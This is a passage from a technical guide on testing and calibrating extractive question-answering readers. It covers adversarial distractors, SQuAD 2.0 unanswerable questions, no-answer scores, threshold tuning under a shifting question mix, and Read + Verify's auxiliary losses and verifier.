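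The success criterion also doesn't quite suit a test of overconfidence. If a system only shows answers with a probability above 0.8, the criterion counts a rise in the old answer's probability from 0.52 to 0.58, which the user would never see, but leaves out a fall from 0.98 to 0.95, after which the system would still show the answer. A tester can fix this by counting the altered questions on which the old answer's probability stays above the system's own threshold.

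Some of the results help to explain the fault. Questions starting with "what" made up 56.4% of those on which the search failed and 42.1% of those on which it succeeded. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "what" gives little indication of the type of answer, so the reader can't rely on type alone. Questions with place names were especially vulnerable, which fits the idea that similar words have similar vectors. However, "Robert Oppenheimer" and "Fort Caroline" are unlikely to have similar vectors, and in that example the reader's answer seems not to have depended on the name.

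### Questions written to be unanswerable

Programs that alter existing questions produce only a few kinds of unanswerable question, so Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write them for SQuAD 2.0. Each worker received a whole article from SQuAD 1.1 and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that couldn't be answered from that paragraph. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible but wrong answer, which the worker highlighted.

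The workers also saw the existing SQuAD 1.1 questions, so that the new ones would look similar. An example in the instructions changes a question about how the United Nations Development Programme defines decentralization to one about how the local government defines it. Rajpurkar and colleagues removed the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, since many of them had misunderstood the task and given up. That left 53,775 unanswerable questions. About a third of the training questions and about half of the development and test questions are unanswerable.

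The table gives the full breakdown of the 100 questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected, a random sample from the development set.

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The paragraph doesn't imply any answer | 24% | It names the cause of the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered the bacterium. |
| A different name, number or date | 21% | It describes a projection in a third report, and the question asks about the fourth. |
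| An antonym | 20% | An extinction let rainforest spread, and the question asks which extinction made it decline. |
| Something incompatible with the text | 15% | A company waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally. |
| A negation added or removed | 9% | Pharmacies outsource some work, and the question asks what they have never outsourced. |
| A condition that nothing meets | 4% | Troops left a city and later returned, and the question asks after which battle they left for good. |
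| None: the question is answerable | 7% | An error in the dataset. |

If the test set is also 7% mislabelled, a perfect reader would lose about three points for giving correct answers. The true share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 14%, because the sample was only 100. These errors distort a study of confidence more than an average score, because a good reader will give the correct answer to a mislabelled question a high probability, and the scoring will record a confident mistake.

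Abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 1 and giving any answer scores 0, for both EM and F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained three readers that could abstain. The best scored 66.3 F1 on the test set, while people scored 89.5. A program that always abstains would score 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable. The best reader's score was therefore closer to that program's score than to the human score. On SQuAD 1.1, a reader of the same design had scored 85.8, only 5.4 points below people.

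Those results are from 2018, and scores soon rose. In *SQuAD2-CR*, Lee, Hwang and Cho (2020) referred to readers' "super-human accuracy".

Automatically generated unanswerable questions were much easier for readers than those in SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues retrained the same three designs on two kinds of generated questions. The first, from Clark and Gardner, pairs a SQuAD question with another paragraph from the same article that shares words with the question. The best reader scored 83.0 F1 on a mixture of these and ordinary questions. The second edits a question with rules like AddSent's, and the best score was 89.6 F1. The best score on the SQuAD 2.0 development set was 67.6 F1.

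The substitute paragraphs were often barely relevant and were not guaranteed to contain a plausible answer. The edited questions stayed on topic but differed from the originals only in swapped names, numbers and antonyms, so a reader trained on them had presumably learned to detect those swaps.

Current systems still make more mistakes when the passage is on topic. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested four language models on legal questions with passages that lacked the answer. The models easily rejected off-topic passages, but when a search engine had picked passages on the right topic, they correctly declined only 74% to 77% of the time.

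The plausible answers account for about half of the readers' wrong answers to unanswerable questions. But the crowdworkers had the paragraph in front of them and were trying to write misleading questions, so we can't use SQuAD 2.0 to estimate how often users will ask unanswerable questions, or to tell whether readers fail in the same ways on questions that arise naturally.

### Which results show confident errors

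Jia and Liang's results and the first SQuAD 2.0 results show only that readers make errors. Both papers report F1, which is the same whether the reader gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. Feng et al. and Welbl et al. recorded probabilities, so their results show unjustified confidence, though on questions chosen by a search.

Testers can also use distractor sentences and written questions to find confident errors if they save the reader's probabilities. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) took a RoBERTa reader trained on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on AddSent passages and, for comparison, on questions from TriviaQA. They ranked its answers by MaxProb and measured the F1 of the most confident ones.

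| Answers kept, most confident first | F1 on AddSent | F1 on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| 50% | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| All | 68.0 | 62.1 |

The reader did slightly better on AddSent than on TriviaQA overall, but its confidence was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Discarding the less confident half of the answers raises F1 by 14 points on TriviaQA but only 4 on AddSent. These figures also imply that the least confident quarter of answers scored about 61 on AddSent and 35 on TriviaQA. So the reader was nearly as confident when a distractor had misled it as when it was right, and a threshold on MaxProb would remove few of the errors. The table doesn't show how far the probabilities exceeded the reader's accuracy, because it uses only their order.

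Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, trained a *calibrator*, a separate classifier that predicts whether the reader's answer is correct, mainly from the reader's highest probabilities. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. For a reader trained on SQuAD 1.1, the calibrator reached 75.5% on a mixture of SQuAD and Natural Questions. It reached only 59.2% on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and 53.7% on AddSent, which adds distracting sentences, even though its training had included examples of each kind.

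Ye and Durrett gained more from a similar calibrator, which raised the F1 of the most confident quarter of answers on AddSent from 72.4 to 81.4. The two papers used different readers and different definitions of a correct answer, so it's hard to say exactly how much information the probabilities contain. In both papers, the ordinary confidence score only weakly indicates which answers a distractor has made wrong.

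### A procedure for testing a reader

Researchers still use these tests. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses SQuAD 2.0 to test resistance to surface clues, alongside datasets that remove a supporting document or replace the supporting passages with misleading ones.

1. Run the reader on ordinary answerable questions. Save the answer, its probability, the raw span score and any no-answer score for every question, here and in all later steps. If the system will use a threshold, set it now on separate data and leave it alone.

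2. Run the same questions with a distractor added to each passage, so that nothing else differs. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) makes this kind of like-for-like comparison for a language model and finds that distracting passages consistently lower its accuracy. Put the distractors in different positions and vary the fake answers. To compare several readers, give them all the same distractors, as AddOneSent does, because AddSent picks a different worst case for each one. If a program writes the distractors, check a sample by hand. The criteria in *Lost in the Noise* (2026) are a good basis: the fake answer should have the same type as the real one, make sense in context and leave the premise of the question intact.

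3. Replace names in the questions and count how often the old answer stays above the threshold. Have someone read at least 100 of these cases, since some altered questions will still have the same answer. If the count is high, use input reduction to find out which words the reader ignores.

4. Run unanswerable questions that have a plausible answer in the passage. SQuAD 2.0 will do for a reader of encyclopedia text. For other material, it's better to write new questions on the documents the system will actually use. Sort the errors by the reason each question is unanswerable, because a reader may handle swapped names well and negation badly. For SQuAD 2.0, *Cause and Rationales for Unanswerability in SQuAD 2.0 Dataset* provides labels in six classes.

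5. Report answerable and unanswerable questions separately. When Welbl and colleagues added altered questions to their reader's training, its overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at 76.5. But its F1 on answerable questions had dropped from 77.1 to 72.2, and its score on unanswerable ones had risen from 76.0 to 80.7. The average concealed a real change in behaviour. Include the score for always abstaining as well, since it depends on the mix of questions.

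6. Where possible, pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one on the same passage. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets described in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), mixes both kinds so that a model can't do well by declining everything. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a stricter score for questions about images, called dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the system answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on its unsolvable partner. For the conservation passage, a reader would have to name the 1940 act and decline to name the 1937 treaty. Always answering and always abstaining both score zero.

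7. For each test, report the share of wrong answers above the threshold and the accuracy of the most confident quarter of answers, along with the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Then read the most confident errors on unanswerable questions one by one, because that is where mislabelled questions are likely to collect.

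## Adding a no-answer score and setting its threshold

A softmax over spans alone gives a reader no way to decline a question, because the span probabilities always sum to 1. The usual solution is to add an option meaning "the passage does not answer this". Its score, the *no-answer score* z, goes into the same softmax as the span scores. The builder then chooses how high the no-answer probability must be before the reader declines.

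### One softmax for the spans and the no-answer option

Clark and Gardner derive the new training objective from the ordinary one. As before, s(i) is the start score of word i and e(j) is the end score of word j. If the correct answer starts at word a and ends at word b, the ordinary loss is

−log [exp(s(a)) / Σ exp(s(i))] − log [exp(e(b)) / Σ exp(e(j))].

Adding the logarithms multiplies the two fractions, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The same loss is therefore

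−log [exp(s(a) + e(b)) / Σ exp(s(i) + e(j))],

where the sum covers every pair of a start and an end, including impossible pairs in which the end comes first. This is a single softmax over spans, so another option can simply join the denominator. For an answerable question, the loss becomes

−log [exp(s(a) + e(b)) / (exp(z) + Σ exp(s(i) + e(j)))],

and for an unanswerable question it is

−log [exp(z) / (exp(z) + Σ exp(s(i) + e(j)))].

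Clark and Gardner print the exponent as a *product* of the start and end scores, as do Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018) in *Read + Verify*, which uses the same objective. The derivation requires a sum. Code that copies the printed formula would give a high score to a span with a bad start and a bad end, because start and end scores of −3 and −4 have a product of 12.

The two passages with identical softmax probabilities show the effect of z. Their span scores were 6, 2 and 1 in the first passage and −1, −5 and −6 in the second. If z is 2 for both, exp(z) is 7.4. This is small compared with the total of the first passage's exponentiated scores, 413.5, but about 20 times the second passage's total of 0.377.

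| | Top span, without a no-answer option | No answer | Top span, with a no-answer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First passage | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.958 |
| Second passage | 0.976 | 0.951 | 0.047 |

The reader still answers from the first passage but now gives no answer for the second. The new score for the first passage is the old score multiplied by the probability that the passage contains an answer: 0.976 × (1 − 0.018) = 0.958.

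These probabilities depend on how the reader was trained. Suppose the first passage appears in training with a question it doesn't answer. The no-answer probability is 0.018, so the loss is 4.04, and the next training step raises z and lowers the top span's score. Training on SQuAD 1.1 never makes this correction because every question in it has an answer.

Adding a constant to every score, including z, still doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If the second passage's scores were 6, 2 and 1 and its z were 9, the reader would decline with the same probability of 0.951. The gap between z and the span scores is therefore meaningful, even though a raw span score still isn't.

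Another weakness, which Hu and colleagues point out, is that an overconfident span score lowers the no-answer probability, because the probabilities sum to 1. If the top span in the first passage scored 9 instead of 6 and z stayed at 2, the no-answer probability would fall from 0.018 to 0.0009. A plausible span can therefore keep the reader from detecting that the passage has no answer, so Hu and colleagues also train the no-answer score separately.

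### Where the no-answer score comes from

In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) used the simplest design. They appended a single trainable number, b, to both BiDAF's list of start scores and its list of end scores. Choosing b in both lists means "no answer", so the no-answer total is 2b. After training, b is the same for every question and passage. Levy and colleagues describe it as a learned threshold that makes the reader sensitive to the absolute size of its scores. If all the span scores in a passage fall by 7, b stays the same, so the no-answer probability rises.

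Clark and Gardner compute a different no-answer score z for each question and passage. An extra layer takes three weighted averages of the word vectors. The first gives the most weight to likely answer starts, the second gives the most weight to likely ends, and the third uses weights learned for this purpose. A small two-layer network turns the three averages into z. The score can therefore reflect what the likely answers are, but it can also drift up or down along with the span scores.

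BERT's no-answer score requires no new parameters. BERT's input begins with a special marker, and the network computes a vector for this marker as it does for each word. Devlin and colleagues treat an unanswerable question as one whose answer starts and ends at the marker. The no-answer score, which they call the null score, is the marker's start score plus its end score. Because the marker's vector depends on the whole input, the null score varies from question to question.

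No experiment isolates the effect of these designs, but Rajpurkar and colleagues' results on SQuAD 2.0 allow a rough comparison. They trained Levy and colleagues' reader and two versions of Clark and Gardner's, one with word vectors from ELMo, a pre-trained language model. The table adds the BERT results, from a single large model. All figures are test F1 scores.

| Reader | No-answer score | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
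|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | One learned number | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| Clark and Gardner | Extra layer | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| Clark and Gardner, with ELMo | Extra layer | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| BERT | Score of the first marker | 91.8 | 83.1 |

Without ELMo, Clark and Gardner's reader led by 3.7 points on answerable questions but by only 0.2 once unanswerable ones were included. Its lead on the SQuAD 2.0 development set was 2.2 points, so the extra layer may help a little, but it didn't solve the problem. BERT did far better with a simpler mechanism, most likely because of its pre-training, since adding ELMo's pre-trained vectors also helped much more than the extra layer seems to have.

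Levy and colleagues' own results look better because their task was easier. They used questions to extract facts for a database, and made unanswerable examples by pairing a question with a sentence about something else, such as "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence about her being a politician. The reader reached an F1 of 89.4 on people and things absent from training, but only 39.6 on kinds of fact absent from training. F1 combines the precision of the reader's answers with the share of answerable questions it got right. Levy and colleagues also inspected 40 unanswerable examples and found that only 14 had a plausible answer like those in SQuAD 2.0. The reader answered 2 of those 14 and 1 of the other 26.

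The designs of Levy and colleagues and of BERT also assign some probability to meaningless outcomes, such as a start at "Bald" with an end at "no answer", because they apply separate softmaxes to starts and ends. The next table returns to the treaty question, whose plausible answer had a start score of 5 and an end score of 4. In this table, the start and end scores for "no answer" are both 5.

| Outcome | Separate softmaxes | One joint softmax |
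|---|---|---|
| No answer (score 10) | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| "Bald Eagle Protection Act" (score 9) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| All other pairs of words | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| A word at one end and "no answer" at the other | 0.53 | excluded |

In both columns, "no answer" is 2.7 times as probable as the best span, so a reader that picks the more probable of the two will decline. But a reader that declines only when the no-answer probability exceeds 0.5 would decline with the joint softmax and answer with the separate softmaxes. Comparing the no-answer score directly with the best span's score gives the same decision in both cases.

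Long documents create another problem, because the BERT models that Google released read at most 512 word pieces at a time and software has to cut longer documents into overlapping slices. One common method takes the highest span score and the lowest null score from anywhere in the document. It uses the lowest null score because most slices won't contain the answer, even when one does. But suppose one slice has a best span score of 9 and a null score of 11, while another has a best span score of 3 and a null score of 1. The method compares 9 with 1 and confidently returns the span from the first slice, although "no answer" outscored that span in its own slice. Subtracting each slice's null score from its best span score gives −2 and 2, so the reader would return the second slice's span. Comparing scores within a slice is safer because training only fixes the gap between scores in the same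 softmax.

### Choosing between answers from several paragraphs

The same problem arises whenever a reader searches several paragraphs and returns the span with the highest raw score, as Clark and Gardner's reader did. They tried four ways of training it to make its scores comparable across paragraphs, and each included paragraphs without an answer in the training data. For SQuAD, they took the four paragraphs of an article that best matched the question's distinctive words and sampled two of them in each pass through the training data.

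- The *no-answer option* uses the joint objective above, with a separate softmax for each paragraph.
- *Merging* joins the sampled paragraphs into one text during training, with a separator before each.
- *Sigmoid* training turns each start or end score into a probability by itself, using 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). A score of 6 becomes 0.998 and a score of −1 becomes 0.27, whatever the other scores are.
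- *Shared normalization* processes the paragraphs separately but divides by one total for all of them.

For shared normalization, the probability that the answer starts at word i of paragraph p is

exp(s(p, i)) / Σ exp(s(q, k)),

where the sum covers every word k in every sampled paragraph q. Ends work the same way.

Suppose the two example passages are paragraphs of the same article, and the correct answer is the top span of the second. With separate softmaxes, this span has a probability of 0.976 and a loss of 0.025, so training hardly changes the scores. With a shared total of 413.9, its probability is 0.0009 and its loss is 7.0. Training then raises its score and lowers the scores of the wrong spans in the other paragraph. The reader processes the two paragraphs separately, so it has to learn scores that are comparable across them.

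Here, "shared normalization" means only that the paragraphs share one normalizing total. Hu and colleagues use the term for the softmax that combines span scores with a no-answer score.

Clark and Gardner tested the four methods on SQuAD and on two versions of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In TriviaQA web, each question comes with one web document that contains the text of the answer. In TriviaQA unfiltered, each question comes with all the documents found by a web search, with no indication of which ones contain the answer.

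| Training | SQuAD F1 when given the right paragraph | Searching a whole SQuAD article | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.78 | Gets worse beyond two paragraphs | Improves with more text on web, eventually gets worse on unfiltered |
| No-answer option | 80.71 | Better than ordinary training | Clearly better than ordinary training on web |
| Merging | 80.26 | Better than ordinary training | Tied for best on web |
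| Sigmoid | 79.05 | Better than ordinary training | Considerably worse on single paragraphs |
| Shared normalization | 80.23 | Best, with a peak F1 of 72.37 at 15 paragraphs | Tied for best on web, best on unfiltered |

Shared normalization lowered the score by about half a point when the reader had the right paragraph, but it was the only method that didn't lose accuracy on SQuAD articles as the number of paragraphs grew. Its F1 was still about 8 points lower on whole articles than on single paragraphs, though some of that loss is unavoidable. Clark and Gardner examined 500 SQuAD questions and found that 10% make sense only with their original paragraph, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?"

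On TriviaQA web, the reader scored 66.0 F1 when it read one selected paragraph per document. After training with shared normalization, it read several paragraphs and scored 71.3 on the test set, compared with 56.7 for the best earlier system. Clark and Gardner also switched to longer paragraphs between the two results, so shared normalization may not account for the whole gain over 66.0.

They suggest that the no-answer option and merging performed worse because neither prevents all of a paragraph's scores from shifting together. With the no-answer option, z can shift along with the other scores. Merging puts several paragraphs in one softmax, which makes their scores comparable during training. In use, however, the reader processes each paragraph separately, and its training doesn't fix the level of its scores from one run to the next.

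Sigmoid training avoids the shift but still gives poor results, which Clark and Gardner suspect are due to mislabelled answers. TriviaQA provides only the text of an answer, so they labelled every occurrence of that text as correct. For a question about which British general was killed at Khartoum in 1885, the passage mentions "Gordon" several times, mostly in sentences that don't report his death. Their softmax loss uses the combined probability of all the occurrences, so the reader can keep the loss low by giving a high probability to only the relevant one. The sigmoid loss is low only if every occurrence gets a high probability, including the irrelevant ones.

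The TriviaQA results also suggest that shared normalization reduces guessing. It did much better than merging on the questions where people had checked that the document supports the answer. The two methods performed equally well on the full web set, where annotators estimated that only 75.4% of documents contain enough evidence. Clark and Gardner conclude that shared normalization is better at extracting clearly stated answers but worse at guessing the others, which is an advantage when the goal is to reduce overconfidence.

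However, shared normalization does not let a reader return no answer. In training, at least one of the sampled paragraphs always contained an answer, and the span probabilities still sum to 1 across the set. If a search returns ten irrelevant paragraphs, one of their spans may still get a high probability. A system that might retrieve no answer also needs a no-answer option or a minimum score for the highest-scoring span.

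Haystack, an open-source framework for building search and question-answering systems, still scores every span independently in its TransformersExtractiveReader. According to the reader's documentation page, deepset's *Transformers*, this fixes a common problem in other software, where normalizing each document's answers separately makes them hard to compare across documents. The reader replaces an older component that was due for removal in Haystack 3.0, according to deepset's *ExtractiveReader*.

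Unlike the scores above, Haystack's no-answer score is the probability that all the returned answers are wrong. It depends on the span probabilities, so a wrong span with a high probability lowers it. The score also falls as more answers are returned, so anyone who changes that number from the default of 20 should reset the threshold.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule is to decline when "no answer" scores higher than every span. Devlin and colleagues add an adjustable margin, τ, and have BERT answer only when

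best span score > null score + τ.

They chose the threshold τ that gave the highest F1 on the development set. Rajpurkar and colleagues did the same with a threshold on the no-answer probability.

Finding the best threshold takes one pass through a set of held-out questions. The method in *squad metrics*, a published version of the SQuAD scoring code, starts with the score the reader would get by declining every question, which is one point for each unanswerable one. It then counts the reader's answers one at a time, in order of increasing no-answer probability. An answerable question adds the F1 of the reader's answer, and an unanswerable one subtracts a point. The best threshold is the no-answer probability at which the running total is highest.

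Here is the calculation for six invented questions. The total starts at 3 because three of them are unanswerable.

| No-answer probability | Answerable? | F1 of the reader's answer | Total if the reader answers this question and all those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Yes | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.10 | No | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | Yes | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.35 | Yes | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.60 | No | 0 | 3.8 |
| 0.90 | No | 0 | 2.8 |

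Any threshold from 0.35 up to just below 0.60 gives the best total, 4.8 out of 6, which is an F1 of 80. There are too few questions to narrow that range. The reader still gives a confident wrong answer to the question with a no-answer score of 0.10. A threshold low enough to block that answer would also block two good ones, so the F1 would fall. Thresholding works only when the no-answer score ranks the questions in roughly the right order.

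The best threshold for EM may differ from the best one for F1, because partly correct answers earn nothing under EM. *squad metrics* therefore calculates both thresholds. The final test should use different questions from those used to set the threshold, although there is little risk of overfitting a single number to SQuAD 2.0's 11,873 development questions. BERT's F1 was higher on the test set (83.1) than on the development set (81.9), where Devlin and colleagues tuned τ.

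### When the share of unanswerable questions changes

A greater risk is that the share of unanswerable questions differs between the held-out set and the questions the system will receive. Even within SQuAD 2.0, the share is 33% in the training set (43,498 of 130,319) but 50% in the development set (5,945 of 11,873). The shares differ because Rajpurkar and colleagues removed articles without unanswerable questions from the development and test sets but kept them in the training set, where only 285 of the 442 articles have any.

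Suppose a reader's no-answer probabilities are calibrated for the training mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and wrongly answering is as bad as wrongly declining. On that mix, the reader should decline when the probability is above 0.50. Now suppose that only the mix changes, and questions of each type look the same as before. The prior odds that a question is unanswerable rise from 1:2 in the training set to 1:1 in the development set, so the odds for each individual question also double.

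A question with a no-answer probability of 0.40 had odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. They are now 1.33, which is a probability of 0.57, so the reader should decline a question that it was previously right to answer. The new break-even point is where the old odds were 0.5, at a probability of 0.33. In general, if u is the share of unanswerable questions in training and v is the share in use, the reader should decline when

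q / (1 − q) > [u / (1 − u)] × [(1 − v) / v],

where q is its no-answer probability. For a reader trained on one-third unanswerable questions, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Unanswerable questions in use | Decline when the no-answer probability is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 33% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.11 |

Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a tuned threshold did slightly better than choosing the most probable option, and they suggest a possible reason is that the proportion of unanswerable questions differs between training and test data. The BERT figures suggest that this difference isn't always the whole explanation. The instructions for Google's BERT code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), give typical SQuAD 2.0 thresholds of −1 to −5. The code subtracts the best span's score from the null score, so the span must score 1 to 5 points higher than the null answer to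 be chosen.

If the passage has one plausible span, the change of mix accounts for a margin of about 1.4. At the new break-even point, a calibrated reader makes "no answer" half as probable as that span, which gives a gap of 0.69 between the start scores and another 0.69 between the end scores. Margins close to 5 need a further explanation, and the obvious candidate is that the reader scores spans too highly on unanswerable questions.

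A threshold can also make a reader decline too many answerable questions. Suppose a threshold tuned on the SQuAD 2.0 development set makes a reader decline 80% of unanswerable questions and 15% of answerable ones. Out of 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, roughly as in that set, it correctly declines 400 and wrongly declines 75. If only 10% of real users' questions are unanswerable, it correctly declines 80 and wrongly declines 135. Most of the questions it declines would then have an answer in the passage, although the reader hasn't changed.

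A builder can estimate the real mix by labelling a random sample of users' questions. If 20 out of 200 are unanswerable, the true share is probably between 7% and 15%, which puts the break-even threshold between about 0.74 and 0.87. Twenty unanswerable questions are too few to tune the threshold on, so it is better to use a larger held-out set and weight its questions to match the real mix. If half the held-out questions are unanswerable but the real share is 10%, each unanswerable question should count 0.2 times and each answerable one 1.8 times. This method doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

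Both the formula and the weights fail if the questions themselves change. Unlike SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers, real users aren't trying to mislead the reader, so their unanswerable questions may get much higher no-answer scores, which would change the best threshold even if the proportion of unanswerable questions stayed the same. New kinds of passage can shift the scores too. The only reliable check is a labelled set drawn from the system's own use, with enough unanswerable questions to show how their scores overlap with those of answerable ones.

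The threshold should also reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. SQuAD's F1 penalizes answering an unanswerable question as much as withholding a perfect answer. If the first mistake does four times as much harm as the second, the break-even threshold on the training mix falls from 0.50 to 0.20. These thresholds only address whether the passage contains an answer, so limiting wrong answers to answerable questions as well requires a threshold on the probability that the answer is correct.

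## Adding auxiliary losses and a separate answer verifier

In a shared softmax, overconfidence in a span lowers the no-answer probability. Hu and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the reader's two tasks, extracting answers and detecting when there is none. To address it, their 2018 system, Read + Verify, adds *auxiliary losses*, extra objectives that train each task separately. After training, a second model, the *verifier*, checks whether the text supports the reader's proposed answer.

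### Training the two tasks separately

The independent no-answer loss puts the no-answer score z through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This turns z into a probability without involving the span scores. The loss is

−log σ(z) for an unanswerable question, and −log (1 − σ(z)) for an answerable one.

In the earlier example, where z is 2, raising the top span's score from 6 to 9 cut the joint no-answer probability from 0.018 to 0.0009, but σ(z) is 0.88 in both cases.

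The new loss matters most when the reader already answers a question correctly. Suppose the span with a score of 6 is the right answer. The joint loss is only 0.04, so joint training hardly changes z, although a z of 2 is high for an answerable question. The independent loss is 2.13, and it pushes z towards negative values. z then becomes meaningful by itself, not only in comparison with the span scores.

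The other auxiliary loss is there because a verifier needs a candidate answer to every question, including the unanswerable ones. The joint loss trains a reader to lower all the span scores for an unanswerable question, not to find the most plausible span. Hu and colleagues therefore added a second pair of start and end scores, s′ and e′, from a layer with the same structure but its own weights. The independent span loss is

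−log [exp(s′(a) + e′(b)) / Σ exp(s′(i) + e′(j))].

For an answerable question, a and b are the start and end of the correct answer. For an unanswerable one, they are the start and end of the plausible answer that a crowdworker highlighted, so on the treaty question this loss rewards the reader for choosing "Bald Eagle Protection Act". If a dataset doesn't label plausible answers, a previously trained reader can supply them.

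The final span probability is the average of the two softmaxes. It is a poor confidence score by itself because half of it comes from scores trained to be high for plausible wrong answers.

The total loss is the sum of the joint loss, the span loss weighted by 0.3, and the no-answer loss weighted by 1. Hu and colleagues chose these weights on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, which they also used to test each loss. The table shows their results without ELMo's pre-trained word vectors. No-answer accuracy is the share of all questions that the reader correctly classifies as answerable or unanswerable.

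| Training | No-answer accuracy | F1 on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint loss only | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Joint loss and span loss | 69.8 | 66.1 |
| Joint loss and no-answer loss | 72.8 | 68.6 |
| All three | 73.1 | 69.1 |

Hu and colleagues remove auxiliary losses from the configuration in the last row. Removing the no-answer loss lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, which they take as evidence that the conflict is real. But removing both auxiliary losses lowers it by only 1.7 points. If the no-answer loss helped simply by preventing the conflict, a reader with neither loss shouldn't beat one with only the span loss.

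Compared with the first row, adding the no-answer loss alone raises accuracy by 1.4 points, while adding the span loss alone lowers it by 1.6. Part of the 3.3-point drop therefore comes from the span loss, whose harm the no-answer loss had been offsetting. The two pairs of span scores have separate output layers but share the network underneath, so training on plausible answers may make unanswerable questions look more answerable. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

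With ELMo, the no-answer loss alone again adds 1.4 points, from 75.3 to 76.7. The span loss alone lowers the score by 0.2, which is too small a difference to rely on with 11,873 questions. Someone building a reader without a verifier can reasonably add the no-answer loss and leave out the span loss.

### Comparing the answer's sentence with the question

The verifier in Read + Verify receives the question, the candidate answer and the sentence that contains it. Hu and colleagues left out the rest of the passage because the clue that a question is unanswerable often lies in a few words. For example, one question asks about the decline of rainforests, while the passage says that they spread out. The researchers tried three designs:

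- The *sequential* verifier joins the sentence, the question and the answer into one sequence. It feeds them to GPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained on a large body of text, and a classifier turns the last position's vector into a no-answer probability.
- The *interactive* verifier processes the sentence and the question side by side, with a mark on the words of the candidate answer. For each word, it takes a weighted average of the other text's word vectors, giving the most weight to the closest matches, and compares the word with that average. It then relates the words within each text to one another before classifying the pair.
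- The *hybrid* verifier joins the output vectors of the other two and trains a single classifier on them.

The system averages the verifier's no-answer probability with the reader's and declines if the result exceeds a threshold. Adding the hybrid verifier, the best of the three, raised no-answer accuracy from 73.1 to 77.1. Hu and colleagues also tried it with stronger and weaker readers:

| Reader | No-answer accuracy, alone | With the hybrid verifier | Gain in F1 |
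|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Gardner's | 69.1 | 75.2 | 4.4 |
| Clark and Gardner's, with ELMo | 70.6 | 76.1 | 3.1 |
| Hu and colleagues' | 73.1 | 77.1 | 2.4 |
| Hu and colleagues', with ELMo | 77.0 | 78.6 | 1.1 |

The verifier added less when the reader was better. The hybrid verifier alone had a no-answer accuracy of 76.2, so with a weak reader, much of the gain may come from adding a better classifier.

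### Which errors the verifier removed

The next table divides the development questions by outcome, again without ELMo. An answer counts as right only if it matches a reference exactly.

| Outcome | Joint loss only | With both auxiliary losses | With the verifier as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 27.8% | 27.0% | 30.3% |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 6.5% | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Answerable, declined | 15.7% | 17.0% | 11.3% |
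| Unanswerable, declined | 37.3% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| Unanswerable, answered | 12.7% | 10.2% | 11.8% |

The auxiliary losses mainly helped on unanswerable questions. The verifier instead recovered many answerable questions that the reader had declined, but the system also answered slightly more unanswerable ones.

This result is disappointing for someone worried about overconfidence, because wrong answers across both kinds of question rose from 16.1% of all questions to 20.2%. The share of the system's answers that were right fell from 62.6% before the verifier to 60.0% afterwards. F1 still improved because the system also gave more right answers.

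This is partly because Hu and colleagues chose the threshold to maximize F1. In their precision-recall plot for the ELMo version, the verifier gave the best precision as long as recall stayed below 80%, so with a stricter threshold, its extra information could have reduced wrong answers instead.

Averaging is also a weak defence against a confident mistake. If the reader's no-answer probability is 0.02 and the verifier's is 0.90, the average is 0.46, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 still answers. Using the verifier as a veto would block that answer. A veto can only withhold answers that the reader would have given, so it can't increase the number of wrong answers, but it also can't supply an answer when the reader declines to give one.

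The verifier's training data also lacked wrong answers to answerable questions, such as "1929" for the year the Bald Eagle Protection Act became law. Hu and colleagues trained it on sentences containing either the correct answer to an answerable question or the plausible answer to an unanswerable one, so it learned to judge answerability more than correctness.

Lee and colleagues labelled the unanswerable questions in part of SQuAD 2.0 by the reason they can't be answered, and compared the ELMo version of Read + Verify with three readers that had no separate verifier. The figures are the percentages of unanswerable questions each system recognized.

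| Reason | Clark and Gardner's reader, with ELMo | Read + Verify | BERT (large) | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different name | 58.5 | 49.2 | 72.5 | 88.2 |
| Different number or date | 59.4 | 79.9 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| Negation | 93.7 | 87.9 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Antonym | 65.1 | 68.0 | 84.7 | 93.7 |
| Incompatible with the text | 62.9 | 62.1 | 80.5 | 94.5 |
| Information missing | 61.6 | 48.0 | 71.7 | 83.2 |

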